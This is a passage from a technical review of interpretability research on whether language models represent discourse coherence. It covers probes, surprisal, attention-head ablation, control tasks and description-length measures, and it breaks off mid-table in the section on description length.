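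Surprisal results are similar. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021), GPT-2's overall surprisal was higher for the shuffled version of a story in 86% of cases. But its surprisal on the last sentence alone was higher after a shuffled context than after an ordered one in 50% of cases, so the order of the earlier sentences had no consistent effect on how well GPT-2 predicted the ending. Some shuffled stories may also have remained coherent enough for their endings to make sense.

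Unlike the tests above, *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021) probes frozen hidden states, using a single linear layer trained on top of a frozen XLNet model. This linear probe scored 71.7% on shuffled articles but only 51.7% on story endings and 53.5% on Wikipedia passages with an intruding sentence. Fine-tuning all of XLNet raised the three scores to 98.2%, 71.8% and 70.9%. The near-perfect score on shuffled articles therefore depended heavily on fine-tuning, and it provides little evidence about what was easy to decode from the model's original states.

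Farag and colleagues also probed the sentence vectors inside seven of their coherence models. The probes tested whether the subject was singular or plural, whether the object was singular or plural, whether two joined clauses had been swapped, and whether a verb disagreed with its subject. Accuracy for the best coherence model was 88.0%, 86.5%, 78.4% and 94.3%, respectively. However, that model's sentence vectors are plain averages of BERT's states, which the coherence training never changed, so these scores describe BERT. A second model passed BERT's states through a recurrent network trained on shuffled articles, and probes on its sentence vectors scored 75.4%, 72.1%, 63.4% and 69.7%. Farag and colleagues suspect that learning to spot shuffled text can make a model lose useful linguistic information. But all four properties lie within a single sentence, so the probes provide little evidence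 about links between sentences.

### Smaller disruptions

*TEXT-CAKE* (Dini, Brunato and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that varies how and where a text is disrupted. It uses four-sentence passages in English, Dutch, Spanish and Italian from Wikipedia, news, TED talks and (for English) fan fiction. A program either swapped two of the sentences or replaced one with a later sentence from the same document, so the topic usually stayed roughly the same. The six possible swaps, four possible replacements and the original make eleven labels, so random guessing is right about 9% of the time.

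Dini and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on this task, so their results show what a model can learn from labelled examples rather than what could be decoded before fine-tuning. The largest, DeBERTa-v3-Large, identified the exact change in 49–58% of English passages, depending on the genre. On a simpler version with three labels (original, swap or replacement), the best multilingual model scored 52–63%. A classifier that counted words and word pairs scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so vocabulary alone was not enough to identify the label.

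Replacements were harder to detect than swaps, even though they bring in material that doesn't belong. This fits what Farag and colleagues had found. Changes to the first sentence were often the easiest to find, possibly because two-thirds of the English Wikipedia passages start at the beginning of a paragraph and opening sentences have a recognisable style. But only about 16% of the English news passages start at the beginning of an article, and DeBERTa-v3-Large did almost equally well on the news passages (57% against 58%).

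Some of what the models learned was specific to a genre. When Dini and colleagues trained on three genres and tested on the fourth, DeBERTa-v3-Large lost 5 or 6 points on most genres and 11 on fan fiction. The smallest model lost 11.5 points on average.

### Rhetorical relations across languages

Corpora annotated for discourse relations are hard to combine because each school of annotation has its own labels. A relation labeled "condition" in one corpus may be labeled "Contingency.Condition" in another. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) mapped the labels of 26 datasets in 13 languages onto 17 shared ones. This let them train one probe on about 224,000 relations and check whether it worked across languages. They tested 23 decoder-only models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

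Eichin and colleagues' probe uses attention scores instead of hidden states. An attention score measures how strongly one position draws on an earlier one, and each layer has several attention heads, each with its own scores. For two related stretches of text, they took three numbers from every head: the highest score within the first stretch, the highest within the second, and the highest from the second back to the first. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. The probe, a network with one hidden layer, computes the label from these.

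Cohere's Aya-23-35B had the highest accuracy, at 58.2%. Always guessing elaboration, the most common label, would score about 27% on the test relations. Accuracy rose with model size, from 46.3% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 56.1% for the largest, and from 42.0% to 56.9% for Qwen2.5. Training data also mattered. Aya, trained on 23 languages, beat models twice its size, while the multilingual BLOOM models scored at most 43.8%.

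Probes on single layers of Aya improved quickly over the early layers and levelled off around layers 10–15 of 40. In later layers, accuracy fell by almost half for Thai and Turkish and by 5–10% for the larger language groups. Eichin and colleagues infer that Aya's representations of the languages are most alike in the middle layers. Combining all the layers worked better than using any single layer.

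A probe trained only on English relations scored 49.0% on Spanish and 45.3% on French, not far below probes trained on those languages (53.7% and 49.0%). On Thai it scored only 22.4%, compared with 86.6% for a probe trained on Thai. The Thai probe scored so high because the annotators of that dataset marked only relations with an explicit connective.

Cues like this seem to matter for other languages too. The probe correctly labelled 785 of 864 attributions, which verbs like "said" usually signal. It got only 180 of 761 explanations right and labelled 239 of them as elaborations. Using only the attention scores within each stretch of text, and none linking the two, still gave 45.5%. The scores within the second stretch depend partly on the first, because the model processes the second with the first as context. The probe can therefore predict many relations from input that contains little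 evidence of a comparison between the two stretches. Testing whether the model uses these relations requires interventions, such as those used in recent work on circuits for discourse relations.

### Decoder-only models since 2021

These results make the view of decoder-only models based on GPT-2 outdated. Eichin and colleagues compared their probes with DisCoDisCo, a system that fine-tunes an encoder to classify relations. When trained on all the datasets at once, DisCoDisCo averaged 47.9%, slightly less than a probe on the frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama (49.1%). Separate versions of DisCoDisCo for each dataset did better than any probe, at 65.7%.

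Fine-tuned decoders now also do well. In *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried an encoder and the decoder-only Qwen3-4B for a competition with 38 datasets and 17 labels. The decoder was stronger, and their entry reached an average accuracy of 71.28%.

Models have improved even more at ordering sentences. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) prompted several models to reorder shuffled texts without training them on the task. DeepSeek-R1 ordered 77.1% of five-sentence stories perfectly and GPT-5-mini 75.7%, while random guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. Long research abstracts were much harder, and GPT-5-mini ordered only 17.8% of them perfectly.

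The same models did poorly when asked to name rhetorical relations. GPT-5-mini scored between 36.0% and 56.8%, depending on the annotation scheme, and Qwen3-32B between 29.9% and 40.3%. Ju and colleagues' system, built from a Qwen3 model an eighth the size of Qwen3-32B, scored between 64.9% and 83.0%. Its advantage probably comes partly from having learned the annotators' conventions, such as where elaboration ends and explanation begins. A probe trained on thousands of annotated relations can learn those conventions too, so some of its accuracy may reflect the labelling scheme rather than what the language model computes about the text.

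## Probes for coherence in matched pairs of short texts

A probe trained on annotated relations or shuffled articles can succeed for many reasons other than coherence, such as the presence of a connective or the annotators' habits. Matched pairs rule out most of these. The two texts in a pair are identical except for a change that makes one of them incoherent, so their topic, style and length hardly differ. Matched pairs take a lot of work to write, and the studies that use them are small, but the pairs let researchers compare what a probe can decode with how the model responds to the same text.

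The easiest response to measure is surprisal. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* reports several tests that change only a word or two. One test replaces a connective in a European Parliament speech with a different one and measures GPT-2's surprisal at the words that follow. When the original was "since" in its temporal sense, those words were more surprising after the wrong connective in 94–98% of cases, depending on the replacement. When it was "as" in the sense of "because", the figure ranged from 28% to 80%. Another test uses DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations, to compare pairs of statements such as "I am a nurse" and "I am a kindergarten teacher", which clash only if the same person makes both. The second statement was more surprising from the same speaker than from a different one in only 59% of 4,041 pairs, although some of the pairs weren't contradictory.

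Two studies from 2026 combine surprisal with probes. One uses Dutch stories containing the word "again", and the other uses English stories in which people act out of character or events don't fit their setting. Neither study tested the strongest current systems, because probing requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies don't release for their leading models. The largest model has 9 billion parameters in the Dutch study and 72 billion in the English one.

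### Eating an apple again

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave ten language models short stories that linguists had written for experiments on human readers. In one story, Megan is hungry and finds a full fruit bowl in her hotel lobby. The next sentence describes one piece of fruit that she ate and one that she did not eat. In English translation, the last sentence begins "Next morning, Megan again ate an apple", which makes sense only if she has eaten an apple before. The middle sentence has four versions:

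| Version | Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Earlier apples | Coherent? | Surprisal, GPT-Neo | Surprisal, GEITje |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple–apple | a yellow apple | a green apple | 2 | yes | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| apple–pear | a yellow apple | a green pear | 1 | yes | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| pear–apple | a yellow pear | a green apple | 1 | no | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| pear–pear | a yellow pear | a green pear | 0 | no | 13.3 | 17.4 |

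The last two columns give the average surprisal, in bits, of "een appel" ("an apple") or the corresponding phrase in the other stories. There were 36 stories on different subjects, for a total of 144 texts. GPT-Neo is a Dutch model with 125 million parameters, and GEITje is a model with 7 billion parameters that was adapted to Dutch.

In the pear–apple version, the apple is a distractor because the story mentions it but Megan didn't eat it. Readers sometimes miss this and read on as if the text made sense. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion, and it resembles the agreement errors that people and models make when a plural noun is near a singular subject.

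All ten models ranked the four versions in the same order, with the lowest surprisal for apple–apple and the highest for pear–pear. In GEITje, surprisal was about 9 bits lower in the incoherent version that mentioned an apple Megan did not eat than in the incoherent version that mentioned no apple. It was almost 4 bits lower still when she ate that one apple instead. In GPT-Neo, these differences were about 5 bits and just under 1 bit. Most of the difference between the best and worst versions therefore came from whether the word had occurred before, and a smaller part from whether the earlier apple could justify "again".

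Repetition has this effect even when the earlier word is irrelevant. In experiments with GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that any word in the prompt became more probable later, even if the researchers had picked it at random. The effect, which they call contextual entrainment, was stronger when the prompt contained a false statement such as "bananas are green".

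A second set of 36 stories has two people and no negation. A manager and an assistant each eat a piece of fruit, and later the manager "again" eats an apple. When only one of them had eaten an apple earlier, GEITje's surprisal was 4.9 bits if it was the manager and 8.5 if it was the assistant. GPT-Neo's surprisal barely depended on who had eaten the apple, at 9.4 and 9.5 bits. A third set used "too" in place of "again", as in a story about an acquaintance who is "also a businessman". In this set, the models trained mainly on Dutch had similar surprisal whether the one earlier match was in the right place or the wrong one.

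### Comparison with human readers

In *Coherence illusions and failed binding in discourse processing*, Kloostra, Nouwen and Dotlacil recorded the eye movements of people reading the two-person stories. People read more slowly when the manager had not eaten an apple, which made the story incoherent. In these incoherent stories, they tended to read faster, and judged the text more acceptable, if the assistant had eaten one. The models' surprisal follows the same pattern.

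In coherent stories, a second apple seemed to speed up reading but made people rate the story as less acceptable. Surprisal was lower with two apples than with one, which matches the reading times but not the ratings. People went back to reread most often when exactly one of the two characters had eaten an apple, whether or not the story was coherent. Kloostra and colleagues suggest that readers remember the people and the fruit but lose track of who ate what.

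Takmaz and colleagues tested the match by using surprisal to predict how long people looked at the phrase containing the critical noun. When GEITje's surprisal rose by one standard deviation, total viewing time rose by about 7% in the one-person stories and 12% in the two-person stories. Across two models, two sets of stories and three measures of viewing time, surprisal was a significant predictor in 11 of 12 tests. When the analysis controlled for which version of the story a person was reading, surprisal remained significant in only 5. Much of the match therefore comes from people and models responding similarly to the four versions, and less from agreement about individual stories.

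### Switching off 25 attention heads

To find out which parts of the model were responsible, Takmaz and colleagues looked at its attention heads. Each head divides its attention among the earlier words, and the entropy of this division measures how spread out it is:

H = −Σ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to word j. A head that attends to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its attention equally among eight words has an entropy of 3 bits.

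In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, they measured each head's entropy at "again" and selected the heads whose entropy differed most between the pear–apple and pear–pear versions. They then switched these heads off by zeroing the vectors each head collects from earlier words, so the heads still attended to the same places but contributed nothing. With 25 heads off, the surprisal of "apple" stayed the same in the pear–pear version and changed in the other three. Switching off the same heads had a similar effect in the two-person stories, but in the "too" stories it changed the surprisal in all versions.

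Takmaz and colleagues concluded that these heads probably track what "again" refers back to, including when the reference is an illusion. The intervention shows that the heads contribute to the model's predictions, but heads that only make repeated words more probable would produce the same pattern. The pear–pear version is the only one without an earlier apple, so such heads would have nothing to repeat there. The selection method also favours them, because the two versions used to select the heads are both incoherent and differ in whether an apple has been mentioned.

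Switching off 25 other heads, out of the 384 in a model of this size, would be a helpful comparison, but Takmaz and colleagues don't report it. Surprisal didn't change in the pear–pear version, which at least suggests that the ablation didn't damage the model's predictions in general.

Takmaz and colleagues also tried a measure called energy, which compares an attention head's query at the current word with the keys of the earlier words. A close match should give low energy. Yet the apple–apple version, which is fully coherent, had the highest energy in the later layers, so energy differs between the versions but doesn't rank them by coherence. They attribute the high energy to the critical word matching several earlier words at once. In their formula, however, an additional match lowers the energy, all else being equal, so the result remains unexplained.

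### A probe with 71.88% accuracy

Takmaz and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the final-layer hidden states of the same GPT-2 model to identify which of the four versions the model had been given. They split the stories at random ten times, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. The best test accuracy was 71.88%, compared with 25% for guessing, and they concluded that models keep track of the discourse quite well.

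The ablation doesn't show whether the model uses what this probe found. Takmaz and colleagues chose the heads by attention entropy, not by their effect on the probe, so the 25 heads and the probe may concern different information. Testing this would require changing the hidden state along the directions that the probe reads. If the probe reads the state at "apple", that change could not affect the surprisal of "apple", because the model has already predicted the word by then. A final-layer state contributes only to the prediction of the next word, which in the Dutch sentence is "gegeten" ("eaten").

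The paper doesn't specify whether the 71.88% accuracy comes from one split or all ten, and arithmetic that is not in the paper shows that either is possible. A fifth of 36 stories is 7.2, so each test set must have contained seven or eight stories. Seven stories give 28 texts, and no whole number of correct answers out of 28 comes to 71.88%. Eight stories give 32 texts, and 71.88% could be 23 correct answers out of 32 in one split or 230 out of 320 over ten.

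If the figure is 23 out of 32, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%. Using ten splits would narrow it less than ten independent test sets would, because the splits all draw on the same 36 stories. The figure is probably also somewhat too high, because Takmaz and colleagues made 40 passes through the training data and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test set.

All of this is still far above 25%, but guessing is not the only alternative to tracking coherence. Suppose a probe could read just one thing from the hidden state, namely how many times the critical noun had occurred earlier. The count is 2 for apple–apple, 0 for pear–pear and 1 for the other two versions. The probe would get every apple–apple and pear–pear text right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of

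(1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 4 = 75%.

That is higher than the reported score, and it requires no information about what Megan ate. A control task would not reveal the problem, because the number of earlier apples is a real property of the text, so the probe would not have to memorise anything.

The probe's errors show that it was not simply counting. According to Takmaz and colleagues, it mostly confused apple–apple and apple–pear with pear–apple. A probe that only counted would also confuse apple–pear with pear–apple, but it would never mistake two apples for one. The calculation therefore shows only that a method that ignores coherence could reach 72% accuracy, not that the probe used such a method.

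Both kinds of error confuse a coherent text with an incoherent one. If all nine errors in 32 texts were of these kinds, the probe would also have been 72% accurate at separating coherent from incoherent texts, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting apples would again give 75% accuracy.

A better test would compare only the apple–pear and pear–apple versions. They contain exactly the same words, so no bag-of-words method, including counting, can separate them. The only difference is which fruit Megan ate. Eight test stories would provide only 16 such texts, and random guessing would usually get between 4 and 12 right, so the comparison should use all 36 stories in turn as test material.

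Even this comparison has a loophole. In the one-person stories, the fruit that Megan ate always comes first, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the apple comes before the pear. The two-person stories close this loophole, because Takmaz and colleagues have them in both orders. These are the four versions in which only one person has eaten an apple:

| First event | Second event | "The manager again ate an apple" |
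|---|---|---|
| manager eats a pear | assistant eats an apple | incoherent |
| manager eats an apple | assistant eats a pear | coherent |
| assistant eats an apple | manager eats a pear | incoherent |
| assistant eats a pear | manager eats an apple | coherent |

The right answer here depends on the combination of which person and which fruit came first, as in the earlier example of the woman and the pronoun. Either fact alone gives the right answer only half the time. A linear probe's success on new stories would therefore be good evidence that the model had already linked the person to the fruit. (In this example, the manager's fruit is also always yellow and the assistant's green, but a probe trained on other stories would have difficulty exploiting that.) GEITje's surprisal suggests that it does make the link, so its hidden states would be good candidates for probing.

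### The vegetarian's cheeseburger

In the second study, the clash depends on knowledge about people and places rather than on a repeated noun. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 pairs of English stories. In one version of the title story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. In the other, she has never worried about her diet. Both versions continue with "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries" and have the same ending. Psychologists had already used 18 of the pairs to study human readers, and de Langis and colleagues wrote the other seven with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

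The researchers tested six models, two of which were trained to write out their reasoning before answering. For each layer, they fitted one linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the sentence that causes the conflict and another to the state at the end of the story. They divided the pairs into ten groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other nine. Both versions of a story were always in the same group, so a probe was never tested on one version after training on the other.

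They also measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word piece, for the sentence that causes the conflict. Finally, they asked the models about the coherence of each story in 30 differently worded or formatted prompts. The table shows how accurately each method separated the coherent stories from the incoherent ones:

| Model | Probe at the conflict | Probe at the story's end | Perplexity at the conflict | Model's own judgment |
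|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

With 50 texts, guessing gets between 36% and 64% right in 19 out of 20 experiments. Probes at the conflict score well above that range, but for the four smaller models, probes at the story's end score within it or only just above it.

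The models' ratings often differed little between the two versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the coherent stories an average of 6.26 and the incoherent ones 6.03. The 70-billion-parameter version did best, with 6.47 and 4.61. Asking for a true-or-false answer instead did not help. The reasoning models sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Qwen3, for instance, described it as odd that a man who takes walks for exercise also does other workouts.

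The comparison between probe and judgment favors the probe, which is applied at exactly the right sentence and was trained on dozens of labelled examples of what counts as incoherent in these stories. The model has to find the problem by itself and judge how serious it is. Judgments like these also improve from one generation of models to the next. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) found that the leading models of early 2025 still struggled with plot holes, especially in longer stories. Results from that period, and from models of this size, are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

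### From hidden state to judgment

We still need to explain why the same models' answers so often fail to identify the incoherence when a simple probe can detect it with 80–96% accuracy.

The information may fade, since nothing forces the hidden states at the end of the story to summarize everything that went wrong before. The drop in accuracy between the conflict and the story's end fits this explanation. De Langis and colleagues also note that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model made the best judgments and had one of the highest probe scores at the story's end. But the other models don't fit the pattern well. At the story's end, the probe scored 0.82 for Qwen2.5 72B and only 0.63 for Qwen3 8B, yet Qwen3 8B made slightly better judgments.

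Alternatively, the information could stay in the hidden states for the cheeseburger sentence, where attention can draw on it at any later point. A probe at the end of the story would then fail even though nothing had been lost. The models' poor judgments would mean that they did not retrieve the information when answering, or that they retrieved it and gave it little weight. Neither probe can show which, because the model produces its rating at a later position, after the question. A probe at that position would show whether the information had arrived. Blocking attention from that position to the cheeseburger sentence would show whether the rating depends on it.

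The information may also help a model with something unrelated to ratings. The fact that Mary is a vegetarian helps a model predict what she orders, and the perplexity results show that the models' predictions did depend on how the story had described her. After she orders, the clash matters much less for predicting the rest of the story, which is the same in both versions. Similarly, the toy model in the first section used coherence for one output but not for another.

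The perplexity results don't show that the models used the information the probe read, because the probe was applied at the end of the sentence, after the model had predicted the words "cheeseburger and fries". The two versions also differ before that sentence, so a probe could pick up some general difference in how the stories introduce their characters, such as more emphatic descriptions in the incoherent versions. Probing the hidden state just before the cheeseburger sentence would reveal this, but de Langis and colleagues report results only for the end of that sentence and the end of the story.

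### Incoherent or just unexpected

It's also possible that the probe detects surprise rather than incoherence. A strict vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is both unexpected and inconsistent, and the two always go together in these pairs. Good stories, however, often depend on events that readers don't expect but can make sense of.

De Langis and colleagues tested this with a third version of the stories, which they call "qualified". It includes the description of Mary as a vegetarian but explains that her friend Joan had overheard people talking about someone else and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is then consistent with the story, although de Langis and colleagues regard it as still unexpected. They trained separate probes to distinguish each pair of versions. The table compares the results with what one would expect under each explanation:

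| Versions compared | If hidden states reflect coherence | If they reflect unexpectedness | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| incoherent and coherent | high | high | 0.80–0.92 |
| incoherent and qualified | high | near chance | 0.41–0.64 |
| coherent and qualified | near chance | high | 0.43–0.54 |

De Langis and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where the probes had trouble distinguishing incoherent stories from coherent ones that contain the same odd event. This suggests that the hidden states may not represent coherence robustly. The two largest models did best, at 0.62 and 0.64. However, these scores come from whichever layer worked best, and with about 50 texts, guessing could produce scores this high.

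The bottom row doesn't fit the unexpectedness explanation either. If the hidden states mainly reflected surprise, a probe should have distinguished a surprising cheeseburger from an ordinary one, but accuracy was close to 50% there too. Perhaps the explanation about Joan makes the order less surprising in some stories than in others, so the qualified versions sometimes resemble the coherent ones and sometimes the incoherent ones. A more direct test would be to train a probe on only the coherent and incoherent versions, then see how it labels the qualified ones.

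De Langis and colleagues have another reason to suspect that the models rely on general expectations. In 10 of the 25 pairs, an event conflicts with its setting, such as rain in the desert. In the other 15, a character acts against an established trait. Probes generally did better on the setting conflicts, which a model could recognise from general knowledge of the world. Perplexity also rose more for setting conflicts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it rose from 16.0 to 31.3 for these and from 6.3 to 11.7 for trait conflicts, averaged over the 18 original pairs.

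In relative terms, however, perplexity nearly doubled for both types of conflict, an increase of about 1 bit per word piece for setting conflicts and 0.9 for trait conflicts. By this measure, calculated from the published averages, the effect was larger for setting conflicts in four models and smaller in two. The perplexity results therefore provide little support for a difference between the two types.

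The evidence that people treat the two types of story alike is also weak. Reading times for the critical sentence were similar (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds), but they don't separate coherent from incoherent versions, so they can't show whether both types of conflict slow readers equally.

Work on single sentences suggests that unexpected events can be distinguished from impossible ones, but not by word probabilities. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared unlikely sentences with impossible ones and found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer". A brake can't issue a parking ticket, but "brake" is closely related to "car". Surprisal is therefore an unreliable test of whether an event makes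 sense, for much the same reason that an irrelevant apple made Megan's second apple less surprising.

Hidden states did better in *Is This Just Fantasy?* by Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025). They used sets of sentences that differ in how possible an event is, such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). To compare two categories, they paired sentences from each, subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences across pairs. This gave a direction in the hidden state, and they classified new pairs by which sentence lay further along it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as sentence probability or better, including for pairs chosen to be misleading.

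One example from Lepori and colleagues concerns someone who is about to stay awake for five hours, five days or five years. The shares of people who called these possible were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on directions in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 9B were 94%, 67% and 25%. Predictions based on sentence probability were 59%, 63% and 60%, so they hardly distinguished between the three cases. Lepori and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that these directions can steer the text a model generates.

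In these sentences, general knowledge is enough to tell whether an event is possible. In a story, whether the same event is coherent can depend on what came before. Applying the method to Mary would require a pair of stories in which the model assigns her order the same probability, but the order contradicts the earlier text in only one.

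## How much of the accuracy belongs to the probe

A probe has its own weights, so its accuracy depends partly on what it learns from the labelled examples. Testing it on new texts doesn't fully separate this from what the model computed, because the same words recur across texts. A probe that has learned which label usually goes with each word can score well on new sentences. Researchers can check for this and related problems without changing the model.

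### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as one of 45 types, such as singular noun or adjective. For comparison, they built a control task. They drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so if "dog" drew label 17, every "dog" in the training and test sentences had label 17. Knowing English doesn't help with such labels. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word from its hidden state and memorising the label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

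selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels.

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

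The four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large ones could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right, so choosing a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation.

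The larger probes also made different mistakes from the linear probe. They often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

An invented example shows how the less accurate of two probes can be the more informative. Suppose the only tags are noun and verb, equally common, and that 900 of 1,000 test words also occurred in training:

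| Probe | Correct on 900 familiar words | Correct on 100 new words | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 864 | 50 | 91.4% | 95.0% | −3.6 |
| Small | 810 | 90 | 90.0% | 59.0% | 31.0 |

The large probe has memorised the usual tag of each familiar word and guesses on the rest. The small probe is right 90% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar words, so it must be using information in the hidden states that carries over to unfamiliar words. The large probe has higher real accuracy but lower selectivity. Comparing the probes' scores on unfamiliar words would also show the difference, but only if the test set contains enough of them.

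A linear probe for parts of speech scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. That would give the probe a shortcut, so its higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

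### Untrained models

Another check applies the same probe to an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put a random network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and the linear probe still scored 96.3%, almost as high as on the trained second layer. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, and for most words, knowing the word is enough to determine the tag.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, went further and reset all of GPT-2's parameters, including the word vectors. The accuracy of their linear probe fell from 89.56% to 38.84%, and that of a probe with hidden layers fell from 94.01% to 47.89%. The two experiments used different models and data, but the contrast suggests that the accuracy of an "untrained" baseline depends heavily on which parts the researcher leaves trained. Resetting everything shows what the architecture contributes, while keeping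 the word vectors shows what a probe can do with word meanings when the model has never learned to combine them.

Li and colleagues also used the reset model to question control tasks. If only the probe can learn arbitrary labels, its accuracy on them should be the same whichever model it reads. It wasn't:

| Method | Arbitrary labels, trained GPT-2 | Arbitrary labels, reset GPT-2 | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
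|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 | 38.84 | 40.81 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.58 | 45.71 | 47.89 | 24.43 |
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 | 13.14 | 19.80 |

In the last method, prompting, GPT-2 itself produces the tag after reading 200 trained vectors placed before the sentence. Prompting apparently learns very little without a trained model, since on the reset model it hardly beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). Its selectivity, however, makes it look like the method that memorises most.

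Hewitt and Liang's own figures show the same dependence. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores for the linear probe of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on the untrained network. They used this variation to argue that word identity is easier to read from some layers than from others. A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the states it reads. Comparing the selectivity of two ordinary probes on the same frozen states is still reasonable. Across layers or models, a difference in selectivity could come from either task accuracy or control accuracy, so a study should report both.

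### An ideal probe measures the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of separating what the probe learned from what the model encodes. They define the information that a hidden state R carries about a label T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. The model computes its states from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing can lose information about the label but can't create it, which gives the data-processing inequality:

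I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same states, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its states. An ideal probe, with unlimited capacity and training data, would therefore do as well on the raw text as on any complete layer. Its score would measure how well texts determine their labels and would not distinguish a good model from a bad one.

A real probe gives only a lower bound on the information,

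I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the average surprisal of the correct labels according to the probe. More accurate probabilities make the bound tighter, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available, however complex. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising a great many words.

Pimentel and colleagues compared the states of a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing the fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits and knowing BERT's state reduced it to 0.23, so context accounted for only 0.16 bits of the reduction. In six of the eleven languages, BERT's states reduced the uncertainty slightly less than the fixed vectors did. In theory that can't happen, because BERT's state also determines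 which word it belongs to. They attribute the result to limited training data.

These impossible results point to the usual reply, that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. The words of a story already contain the evidence about whether it is coherent, so the question is whether the model has put that evidence into a form that a limited decoder can use. The model's own later layers are limited decoders too. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a sensible aim but point out that it needs a precise definition. The two positions may differ less in practice than they seem to, since Belinkov reports later work showing that control tasks and the comparison with simpler vectors are almost equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe.

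### Description length

We can measure ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to communicate the labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that gives a label probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send it. Bob starts without a trained probe, so they train one as the labels arrive.

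Alice sends the first t₁ labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those examples and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue to the end. With blocks ending at t₁, t₂, … , t_S, the total length of this online code is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states),

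where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and i runs from 1 to S − 1.

For example, suppose there are 80 texts and two possible labels. Property A is easy to learn from the hidden states, and property B is harder. In the table, p is the probability that the probe gives each correct label:

| Texts sent | Training texts so far | p for A | Bits for A | p for B | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
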